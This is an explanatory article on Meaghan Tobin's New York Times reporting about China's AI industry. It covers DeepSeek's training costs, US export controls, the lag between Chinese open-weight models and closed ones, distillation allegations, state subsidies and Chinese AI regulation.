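# Meaghan Tobin's New York Times reporting on China's AI industry

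## Who Meaghan Tobin is and what she covers

Meaghan Tobin reports on technology and business in Asia for The New York Times. Much of her work covers China's artificial intelligence companies, the government that funds and regulates the industry, and the chips that Chinese firms buy abroad or try to make at home. Before joining the Times, she worked for the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong, the online publication Rest of World and The Washington Post.

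Tobin covers AI as part of a wider beat. Prowly's *Meaghan Tobin*, an entry in a database that publicists use to find reporters, gives her title as Asia Technology Correspondent and lists eighteen pieces from 2025, excluding a duplicate and two Spanish translations. Eight concern AI, chips or robots. The others include several on American tariffs on small parcels and the Chinese garment factories that depended on the old exemption, and one each on Chinese consumer brands in Brazil, digital currencies in Hong Kong and Labubu, Pop Mart's lucrative plush elves. Judging by the summaries, she approaches AI mostly through commerce and trade policy, writing about funding, sales and restrictions much more than about how the models work.

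### Career

Tobin became a reporter in 2018, at the South China Morning Post. Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce company, had bought the newspaper two years earlier. Alibaba now also builds AI models and appears in her Times stories. Before becoming a reporter, Tobin had studied Mandarin in Taipei, at National Taiwan University, and in Beijing, at a language programme run by Stanford and Tsinghua universities. She also holds a master's degree in law and diplomacy from the Fletcher School at Tufts University. These details come from *Washington Post hires Tobin to cover China tech and business* (Roush, 2022), which reproduces the Post's announcement on a trade site for business journalists.

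Both kinds of study are relevant to her beat. Beijing issues its AI rules in Chinese, and Chinese engineers argue about their work in Chinese on Chinese websites. The American restrictions on chips are legal texts that set performance thresholds, which can determine whether Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, may sell a chip to a Chinese customer.

She spent four years studying and then reporting in Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China, and moved to New York during the coronavirus pandemic. She then covered Chinese technology for Rest of World, a non-profit publication about technology outside the West. The Post hired her in December 2022 as a China correspondent for business and technology, starting on 23 January 2023. The paper explained the appointment by citing the growing use of technology in China and across Asia as "an instrument of government power".

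The month she moved to the Times is unclear, but she was writing for it by the summer of 2024. Its print edition of 5 August carried an article on Chinese AI that she wrote with Cade Metz, who covers AI for the paper (Tobin and Metz, 2024). She therefore spent at most a little over eighteen months at the Post. Prowly lists her as based in the United States, but that may just be the newspaper's address.

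The desk that handles such coverage is in South Korea. In February 2026, the Times's business editor, Ellen Pollock, told staff in a memo published by Roush (2026) that Dai Wakabayashi would become Asia business editor in Seoul, overseeing business, economics and technology coverage across the region, including China. Wakabayashi covered Google from San Francisco before moving to Seoul in 2022.

### Covering China from outside it

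The Post sent Tobin to Taiwan when it hired her because, according to its announcement, it was still trying to get visas from the Chinese authorities so that its correspondents could return to Beijing. China had expelled most of the American reporters of the Post, the Times and The Wall Street Journal in March 2020, during a dispute with Washington over the staff of Chinese state media in the United States. By the end of 2022 the Post's China team had no one on the mainland. Its China bureau chief, Lily Kuo, worked from Taiwan with another correspondent and two researchers, and two more researchers worked from Seoul and Hong Kong. Taipei is a workable base for covering China because people there speak Mandarin, the local press is free, the mainland is a short flight away for anyone allowed to enter, and the island makes most of the world's advanced chips.

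Viola Zhou covers Chinese technology for Rest of World, Tobin's former employer. In an interview published by the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, she said that foreign outlets have great difficulty getting journalist visas and that China does not usually let its own citizens work as correspondents for foreign media inside the country. Very few reporters are therefore on the ground. Most reporters, including Zhou, follow people online and phone them.

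Even with a visa, a reporter would still have trouble getting people to talk. American chief executives go on television the day after a success, but Zhou says Chinese ones keep quiet because attention is dangerous for entrepreneurs in China. Founders also expect an English-language reporter to turn whatever they say into a story about rivalry with the United States. The Chinese state runs most of the country's mainstream media, so an interview with a domestic outlet is unlikely to sound critical of the authorities, but speakers have no such assurance with a foreign outlet.

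A reporter's distance from the story matters least when the evidence is public. At the end of 2024 DeepSeek, a small AI company in Hangzhou owned by a hedge fund, released a model that drew the world's attention a month later. Its engineers described in a research paper how few specialised chips they had needed, and that paper is the starting point of the Times article excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Chinese A.I. Start-Up DeepSeek Is Competing With Silicon Valley Giants*. A reporter in Taipei could read the paper as soon as one in Beijing. The same is true of share prices, company filings, regulators' announcements and city governments' notices advertising their new software. A patient reporter who reads Chinese can learn a good deal from such material and can often check one document against another.

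Public documents are a poor guide to whether a public statement is true. A company may publish the number of chips it used for one model but not the number it owns. A court may announce that its clerks now use a chatbot, even if the clerks ignore it. To find out, a reporter usually needs to visit or have a source inside who trusts her, and both are difficult to arrange.

The people who can be observed from abroad are also an unusual group. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, Zhou looked up its researchers on X and found them discussing technical points with counterparts at American companies. She concluded that they were motivated more by pride in their science than by a wish to beat America. That may well be right, and it corrects a lazy assumption in much foreign coverage. But China blocks X, so anyone who posts there from the mainland has gone to some trouble to address foreigners and is likely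 to be collegial toward them. More nationalist colleagues may have been writing elsewhere.

The Prowly entries for Tobin's 2025 stories show a related tilt. Their headlines and summaries name Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Tim Cook of Apple, Donald Trump and his son Eric, but nobody from a Chinese company. The articles themselves may quote plenty of Chinese executives, and American newspapers have reason to put famous Americans in headlines. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if Zhou is right about who will talk. It matters particularly for stories about chip restrictions, because Huang, the most quotable source, sells the chips.

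Some of her subjects need to be reported in person. One story is about a neighbourhood in Hangzhou where programmers meet and swap ideas, and another is about Chinese companies showing their AI products in Shanghai. A reporter can do part of that work by telephone, but has to be there to see who talks to whom.

### Her main AI stories

The stories rely on a few technical terms. *Training* is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. It needs many powerful chips working together, often for weeks. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer users. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. News reports often call such models open source, although many programmers reserve that term for models whose developers also publish the code and details of the training data. *Export controls* are the American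 rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They hinder training most, because a company that cannot buy the best chips may still be able to run inference on weaker ones.

Prowly does not show dates or co-authors. The list below gives exact dates for articles with a confirmed date and byline. The other dates are estimates based on the events in the stories and their order on the page.

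- **5 August 2024, with Cade Metz:** Chinese companies gain on the United States in AI, with open-source technology and under government censorship.
- **18 March 2025, with Claire Fu:** *From Courtrooms to Crisis Lines, Chinese Officials Embrace DeepSeek*, on the model's spread through public offices.
- **May 2025:** *Nvidia's Chief Says U.S. Chip Controls on China Have Backfired*, on Huang's argument that the controls spurred his Chinese competitors.
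- **Mid-2025:** *How Washington Has Tried to Control China's Tech*, on export controls under three administrations.
- **Mid-2025:** *The Coder 'Village' at the Heart of China's A.I. Frenzy*, on Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba.
- **Mid-2025:** *China Is Spending Billions to Become an A.I. Superpower*, on industrial policy, the use of state money and rules to build up a chosen industry.
- **July 2025:** *Nvidia Chips Are Front and Center in China*, on the Shanghai displays and the appetite for more chips.
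- **September 2025:** *Nvidia Broke Antitrust Law, China Says, as Tensions With U.S. Mount*, on a regulator's finding about an Nvidia acquisition.
- **September 2025:** A report that China's factories have more robots at work than the rest of the world put together.
- **Autumn 2025:** *A.I. Is Driving a Stock Market Rally in China, Too*, on the gains of Alibaba and other technology shares.

OODA Loop excerpted the January 2025 article on DeepSeek's rivalry with Silicon Valley. That article would belong near the top if Tobin helped write it, but her byline is unconfirmed. The newest entry on the Prowly page is about Tim Cook's visit to Beijing in October 2025, so the page doesn't cover her work in 2026.

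### Reporting and opinion

People who cite a newspaper article in an argument often write "the Times says" or "Tobin argues" without distinguishing between what the newspaper reports, what its sources claim and what the reporter thinks. In the story about Nvidia's chief executive, the Times reports that Huang said the controls had backfired. The claim that they did backfire is Huang's own, and his company loses sales because of the controls. The headline and summary don't indicate whether Tobin agrees with him. The antitrust story similarly uses "China Says" to attribute the finding to the regulators who made it, and the summary of the Shanghai story attributes the claim that more chips would speed up Chinese progress to unnamed "industry insiders".

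Other statements have no attribution, so the newspaper itself is responsible for them. One is that China has more factory robots than all other countries combined, which anyone can check against the industry's statistics. Another is that Beijing is spending billions on AI, though this depends largely on what counts as spending and as AI.

Judgements that a reporter reaches by weighing evidence and then states in her own voice are harder to classify. According to the library abstract, Tobin and Metz's article "shows that China is catching up". An indexer probably wrote those words, and the reporters may have been more guarded. Either way, "catching up" is a judgement rather than a quotation from a source or a plain fact like a date. It depends on which models one compares and by what measure, and a reader can dispute it without accusing anyone of bias or error.

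Opinion can also enter through emphasis. Zhou complained in CJR that mainstream coverage treats every Chinese business, and even every individual, as competing against America, when most are trying to survive in a crowded home market and would like to stay out of politics. At least five of Tobin's eight technology stories on Prowly present the United States as a rival or adversary in the headline or summary. This is unavoidable in stories about export controls, since their subject is American policy. It is more of a choice in the Hangzhou story, whose summary opens with China vying with Silicon Valley "for primacy" before mentioning the programmers. The antitrust summary mentions that the ruling came on a day of trade talks with the United States. That context is relevant, and a careful reporter would include it, but it encourages readers to suspect a bargaining move that the summary doesn't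 assert. Editors usually write headlines and summaries, so these examples aren't reliable evidence of what Tobin thinks.

She has no known talk, interview or essay giving her own view of Chinese AI or of American policy towards it. This is normal for a Times reporter, because the paper keeps its news staff separate from its opinion section and expects them not to take sides publicly on the matters they cover. The closest thing to a personal appearance listed on Prowly is a Times video from spring 2025 in which she explains how ending a tariff exemption for small parcels would hurt Chinese companies.

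## DeepSeek and the claim that China is catching up

Tobin wrote the January 2025 article on DeepSeek's rivalry with Silicon Valley with Cade Metz, and the Times published it on the 23rd. It covered DeepSeek-V3, which the company had released on 26 December. Three days before the article appeared, DeepSeek had also released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a long chain of steps before it answers. R1 brought DeepSeek to the attention of investors as well as specialists. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 per cent, a loss of $589 billion in market value, and the Nasdaq lost 3 per cent, according to GZERO Media. President Trump called the news a "wakeup call" for American industry but said it would be positive if it meant getting the same result for less money, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

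Tobin and Metz had made a broader version of the case the summer before. Their article in the print edition of 5 August 2024 is almost certainly the same as The Straits Times' *China is closing the AI gap with the US* (2024), which appeared a week earlier. It opens at a conference in Shanghai, where a start-up founder, Qu Dongqi, showed a video of an old photograph of a woman and two toddlers, animated with software from Kuaishou, a Chinese internet company. OpenAI had unveiled a similar generator, Sora, that year but had not opened it to the public, and Qu boasted that his American friends still couldn't use Sora. This is better evidence about availability than about ability, because a company can hold back a product that already works.

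### Four meanings of catching up

People who say China is catching up may mean that Chinese models score as well as American ones on tests, cost less to build, need fewer chips, or match American models sooner after their release. A company might match last year's best model very cheaply and still be a year behind.

In the opening passage that OODA Loop reproduced, Metz and Tobin wrote in their own voice that V3 could match cutting-edge chatbots from companies like OpenAI and Google. They attributed the claim about chips to DeepSeek's engineers and did not estimate the delay.

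The claim about ability holds for ordinary chatbots. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) said V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and 59.1 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. It called these scores comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 did best at mathematics and competitive programming. It scored slightly below Claude on practical software engineering and below both models on factual questions in English. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and it chose to compare V3 with a class of models that OpenAI had begun to move beyond. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had been available in preview since September.

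V3 came out seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a longer delay than the word "match" suggests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on a composite index of test scores, puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus and 9.8 months behind, the widest gap on the chart.

R1 came much closer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the day the open-weight model's parameters became public. R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's o1 preview, which was released on 12 September 2024. This was a remarkable result for a small Chinese company, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, had been only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024.

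### Where the $5.6 million comes from

OODA Loop's notice of the article gives V3's cost as "just $6 million". The figure comes from DeepSeek, which multiplied the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the American rules of the time.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
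| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which shapes it into a useful assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another. The company reported using 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which comes to 2,664,000 chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. Spread over the 2,048 chips in its cluster, that is about 54 days, which matches its statement that pre-training took less than two months.

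*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar figure from theory. It uses the model's size and a standard rule for how much data a model of that size needs, and predicts about 2.9 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek therefore did not need a secret stock of chips for the final run, though the estimate does not cover what the company used before it.

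DeepSeek did train V3 with much less computing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better and took 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100 chip, eleven times as many hours as V3. Most of the difference comes from V3's design. It is a *mixture of experts*, a model divided into many parts of which only a few work on any given token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, while Llama uses all 405 billion for every token, about eleven times as many.

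DeepSeek stated that its total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments", the trial runs in which engineers change or remove one component to see what it contributes. The total would also exclude any failed runs and the cost of creating the R1-series model from which V3 learned to reason during post-training, since the 5,000 hours counted for that stage cover only V3's own training.

Other costs do not appear in the laboratory's accounts. *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025) lists data centres, chips and a large technical staff. A rent of $2 an hour covers a small part of a chip's price, but an owner must pay the full price upfront. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had reportedly bought 10,000 older Nvidia chips before the US government restricted their sale.

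So $5.6 million is a believable cost for one successful training run, but much too low for developing the model. Quartz conflated the two by writing that V3 cost that much "to train and develop", and compared the figure with the tens of billions that American companies were spending on chips. A fairer comparison is with Llama's training, which would cost about $62 million at the same $2 per GPU hour. The $5.6 million also doesn't cover the further training that DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1.

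The evidence in the January article best supports "fewer chips" of the four meanings. It supports "lower cost" only for the final run, and "equal scores" against good chatbots but not against the best American models of the time. It gives little support to "a shorter delay".

### What DeepSeek proved about export controls

Metz and Tobin wrote that V3 raised questions about the unintended consequences of American trade restrictions, which had forced Chinese researchers to get creative with tools freely available on the internet. Three competing accounts of what had happened soon emerged.

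On one account, the controls had failed because a Chinese company had built a strong model with the weakened chips it could get. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely halt such progress. Some thought the controls had also done harm. In *DeepSeek*, Froman (2025) collected the views of fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Kat Duffy argued that the restrictions risked making China the leader in cheap, energy-saving AI, which most governments prefer to ever-larger models. Sebastian Elbaum said scarcity had probably driven some of DeepSeek's gains. Its engineers had programmed their chips at a very low level to get around limits on how fast data could move, and newer Nvidia hardware would have made that work unnecessary.

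The best reply comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. Liang may have said this to get more chips. Still, the remark went against Beijing's interests, because showing the controls to be futile was an important goal of Chinese foreign policy, according to what the analyst Gregory Allen told reporters.

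Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, argued that the controls had not yet taken full effect. DeepSeek had bought most of its chips while the sales were still legal, and the rules, introduced in 2022, did not start to have much effect until October 2023. Nvidia's newest chips were just reaching American data centres, so a gap might reopen as American companies started using them. He added that serving billions of users takes far more computing power than building one impressive model, and that controls could still slow China there.

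Nearly two years later, no large gap in general ability has reopened, which counts against the stronger part of that forecast. But Washington later cleared more powerful chips for sale to China, so this is not a clean test. The point about serving users still holds, because test scores do not measure how many users a company can serve.

A third account is that the savings would have come anyway. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* finds that V3 followed the known relationship between computation and model size, and researchers had been publishing mixture-of-experts designs since at least 2017. Expensive abilities also routinely become cheap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in August 2025 in its running collection *Open-weight models* that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

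A trend does not determine who reaches a given point first, however, and some of the engineering was new. DeepSeek reported that it was the first to successfully train a model of such size with 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. It also devised a schedule that hid most of the time its chips spent exchanging data, the weakness that Elbaum described. The controls probably influenced which savings DeepSeek pursued. But the largest saving, the factor of eleven over Llama, follows from a design that any laboratory could have chosen, which favours the third account.

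Rush Doshi, another of the fellows, said some people credited DeepSeek's success to a covert supply of chips. V3's final training run can be explained without one, because the reported hours match the theoretical estimate. Doshi himself thought that DeepSeek had almost certainly benefited from loopholes in enforcement, and that it was too early to call for weaker controls.

### The gap in December 2026

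Raschka and Epoch AI later estimated the delay, as did Barry, for cybersecurity alone, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading Chinese models in these estimates are Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM.

| Date | What the estimate covers | Delay behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 at release | 130 days | Raschka |
| October 2025 | Average for open-weight models | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
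| May 2026 | Average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity only | 6–7 months | Barry |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |

The general delay has hovered around three or four months rather than shrinking steadily, so the Chinese laboratories have been keeping pace with a fast-moving target more than overtaking it. Kimi's delay was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because time passed while the model stayed the same.

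Estimates of the gap between open and closed models depend heavily on the tests used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap peaked at V3 and narrowed to between two and three and a half months in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. It puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If that difference is general, the published scores make open-weight models look better than they are. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

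Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot charged half as much for it as Anthropic did for Opus, but no less than OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol. Epoch AI estimates that an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, took about an eleventh as much computation as GPT-5, though Epoch labels its computation estimate for GPT-5 speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, but GPT-5 was already more than five months old when Kimi K2.5 was released in January 2026.

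### The distillation dispute

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a less flattering possible explanation for a short delay. The technique is common, and DeepSeek used it openly to pass R1's reasoning on to V3. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of use. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek had held millions of conversations with Claude through thousands of fake accounts and trained its own models on the results. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China attributed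 much of China's "apparent progress" to capabilities extracted from American models.

It is unsettled how much of the narrowing gap between Chinese and American AI is due to distillation. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an unnamed American official who called it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. For V3, a smaller role seems more likely, at least for cost. The model's low chip count comes from its design, which copied answers do not explain, although they could explain part of its test scores.

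A company that relied on distillation would also tend to stay a few months behind its rivals, because it could copy a model only once that model was available to query. That gap may still be small enough to hurt the leader. Michael Horowitz, one of the fellows in Froman's collection, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek's ability to build on other companies' models suggested that being first might bring only a limited advantage.

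### Chinese models in American companies

John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, released their joint report on 20 November 2026 and announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists their examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

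Details of how companies use Chinese models give a better idea of adoption than test scores can. Airbnb told investigators that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Sales figures would therefore miss this use.

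The chairmen compared the trend with the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment through American telephone networks, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. The comparison only partly fits, because a developer cannot take back weights that a customer has already downloaded, and Airbnb runs its copies of the models on servers in the United States. The committees accepted that US hosting greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Companies can still become dependent on the models, and DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. The chairmen also warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and US hosting does not remove that risk. When the committees questioned DoorDash in August, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted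 Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

Customer service and summaries are the kind of repetitive work in which Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open-weight models to spread. It rejects the claim that China is sure to catch up, and predicts that revenue will matter more than ability in the long run. Free downloads bring in no revenue by themselves, and the chairmen believe that Chinese developers have begun trying to make money from their users.

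The chairmen also complained that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. Eleven days later, Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo. It scored 323 on the index that Raschka uses, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for the best closed model. That put the leading American open-weight model about three months behind the leading Chinese one.

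## State money and state rules for Chinese AI

In a July 2025 article on industrial policy, Tobin gave the Chinese government much of the credit for models like DeepSeek's. OODA Loop's *China Is Spending Billions to Become an A.I. Superpower* reproduces the opening, in which she wrote that China's rapid progress was "not an accident". The government had spent a decade putting resources into AI, using the strategy that had made China dominant in electric vehicles and solar power. It had pushed companies to build high-tech goods that the country used to import, and applied the same approach to computing power, skilled engineers and data.

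Tobin reported that the state had pledged $8.5 billion for young AI start-ups. She also described the "mainstream values corpus", a body of state-approved text for training models. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, told her that state support covered everything "from chips and data centers down to energy".

The comparison with cars and solar panels best fits the items at the bottom of Chan's list, power stations and data centres, which a government can pay for much as it can pay for battery plants. Language models are harder to plan for, because the difference between a good one and a mediocre one comes largely from research that no ministry could have specified in advance.

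### How support reaches a company in Hangzhou

Tobin's *The Coders' Village at the Heart of China's AI Frenzy* (2025) opens on a Saturday afternoon in Liangzhu, a quiet suburb of Hangzhou, where aspiring founders described their ideas from a backyard stage while investors heard pitches in the kitchen. The blog *Required experience* (2025) quotes her as reporting that the provincial and local governments had started offering subsidies and tax breaks to new companies a decade earlier, which helped produce hundreds of start-ups in the city.

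Some of this help is older than the AI boom. All About Industries' *Departure for Hangzhou* dates one city programme, Project Eagle, to 2010, seven years before China's national AI plan. Hangzhou was backing young technology companies in general, some of which turned out to be AI companies.

*The Race for Global Domination in AI* describes several kinds of help that cities offer. Hangzhou pledged $140 million one June to subsidise AI firms operating there. Shanghai announced a programme of the same size the next month, then opened an "AI innovation town" with cheap offices. Shenzhen was already spending $70 million a year on local AI firms and research. Chengdu invested $42 million in Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models, to bring a training centre and a research facility to the city.

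A cash subsidy helps a company that has no revenue yet, while a tax break is worth little until the company owes tax. An investment like Chengdu's makes the city a part-owner. A company has to be in the city to receive any of these, so local officials use them to bring jobs and prestige to their own area as well as to support a national industry.

These sums are large for a start-up but small for a company that trains leading models. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, Hangzhou's entire $140 million would buy a little more than two clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3. The money would go much further if founders like those in Liangzhu used it to build products on models that others had already trained.

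Subsidies are only part of what draws people to Hangzhou. Felix Tao, a Liangzhu founder quoted by Slashdot, had worked at Facebook and Alibaba. Tobin reported that people flew in from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen at weekends to hire programmers. The city is at a disadvantage in education. According to ChinaTalk's *How Hangzhou Spawned Deepseek and Unitree*, China's two most prestigious universities, both in Beijing, admitted 0.85 per cent of Beijing's students in 2024 and 0.09 per cent of students from Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province. That gives ambitious parents a reason to register their household in Beijing. Hangzhou's universities also have much looser links with local companies than Silicon Valley's do.

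### Does the state drive the industry?

In April 2025 Tobin reported an estimate that ByteDance, the private Chinese company that owns TikTok, had spent $11 billion on AI infrastructure in 2024. If the estimate is right, ByteDance spent more in that year than the state had pledged to all of China's young AI start-ups.

The two sums are not directly comparable. The $8.5 billion was a pledge that may take years to pay out, while the $11 billion was an estimate of money already spent. Start-ups may use state money for salaries, rent or other needs, whereas ByteDance's figure covers infrastructure such as data centres and chips, some of it possibly outside China. The pledge also covered just one programme. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, wrote that China did not publish its total government spending on AI, but that the total was clearly in the tens of billions of dollars. At least two regional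 governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, then about $14.7 billion.

ByteDance's figure is also uncertain because the company is private and does not disclose its finances, as Reuters noted in a January 2025 report carried by ThePrint. The Financial Times was reporting at the time that ByteDance planned to spend $12 billion on AI infrastructure. By December, SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) put the 2025 estimate at about 150 billion yuan (roughly $22 billion), with 160 billion yuan planned for 2026. Five months later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing spending as much as $70 billion in 2026. Even if these figures are far off, they have risen quickly.

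The source of the money matters more than the exact amount. Bloomberg's sources said ByteDance would pay for much of its 2026 spending from its roughly $50 billion in 2025 profit. A company with that much cash does not need a start-up fund, although it may still benefit from subsidised electricity or engineers educated at public expense.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that the effect of policy "pales in comparison" with access to capital, research talent and computing power. The state helps to supply all three, so his argument only partly answers Chan. It does count against the idea that Beijing planned the success of particular companies.

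Other scholars stress competition between provinces. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), found that Chinese provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion when their provinces' economies grew faster. Officials with that incentive have good reason to copy a neighbour's subsidy, as Shanghai seems to have done within a month of Hangzhou's. This can be wasteful, because several cities may pay for the same kind of office park. But a founder turned down by one city can try another, and no single official has to guess which company will succeed.

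Chan's account and the provincial one are compatible, because state support can be broad without Beijing directing most of it. Tobin's evidence shows that the state made the industry easier to build, but ByteDance and the hedge fund behind DeepSeek paid for their own work on the leading models. The state plays a larger role in chips, where Huawei and SMIC depend on it more.

### China shedding

Chinese companies that want American customers or investors have a reason to play down their ties to China. This practice, which has become known as "China shedding", may involve moving the headquarters abroad, closing the Chinese offices or putting the foreign business into a separate company. Tobin wrote about it in *After TikTok deal, Chinese companies seek new global path* (2026), after ByteDance split TikTok on 22 January into one entity for the United States and another for the rest of the world.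 She called the deal a "final capitulation" after a six-year fight. In the Financial Express version of the article, *Chinese firms search for a new path* (2026), she wrote that some Chinese companies had thought they had found a blueprint for making themselves more acceptable to American officials and investors.

Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, went further than TikTok. Founded in Beijing, it moved its office to Singapore in July 2025. In December Meta announced that it was buying Manus and would close the start-up's operations in China. According to the vendor blog Miraflow, both Washington and Beijing scrutinised the deal, and Chinese officials noted that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. The blog adds that they reportedly barred its two co-founders from leaving the country, and that China blocked the $2 billion purchase on 27 April 2026. A Financial Times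 headline listed in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2026) attributes the review to a fear of "selling young crops", or losing promising technology before it has matured.

The Chinese government had decided that a company could be Chinese because of its people and its code, wherever it had its office. This power is more direct than a subsidy and extends to companies that never took one. Officials have considered using similar power over models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that regulators might restrict foreign access to the most advanced ones, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. New export controls on AI had followed by late October, though Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote in its newsletter that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) is one of the fullest English-language records of Chinese AI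 policy.

### What the rules require

In *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, published on 2 February 2026, Tobin and Xinyun Wu wrote that the government was pushing companies to outpace foreign rivals while complying with "an increasingly complex set of rules" (quoted in Currier, 2026). The government wanted AI to drive economic growth without disturbing social stability or the Communist Party's hold on power.

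The central government issued the most important of these rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to that public are exempt, so they can experiment fairly freely before a launch.

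Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that incites subversion, damages the nation's image or promotes separatism. They must also take steps against discrimination, use lawfully obtained training data and protect users' personal information. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment, and its provider has to file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors may ask where the training data came from and how workers labelled it. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend the service.

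The measures contain no pass mark, and officials and companies settled many of the details later in technical standards. According to Sheehan, a developer must ask its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects before release, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be "correct". Developers must screen their training data in a similar way. These requirements help to explain the mainstream values corpus. A company that trains on text the state has already approved should find the test easier to pass, so the corpus is both a subsidy and a means of censorship.

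The requirements slowed companies down at first. Some waited months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Yet Chinese models largely caught up over the same period, and Sheehan argues from this that regulation and competitiveness can coexist. His example shows that strict rules don't always leave a country far behind, but he does not claim that the rules helped, and nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done without them. He adds that regulators learned from years of meetings with companies and now enforce the rules more reasonably.

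Later rules deal with politics and also with harm to users. On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published draft rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes a translation. Providers would have to remind users that they were talking to a machine, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. They could not design a service to replace a user's social life or simulate an elderly user's relatives. They would also need separate consent before training a model on users' conversations. Most Chinese consumer products train on conversations unless the user opts out, and Geopolitechs expected the consent rule to make this data almost impossible to obtain.

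Five agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares it with the draft.

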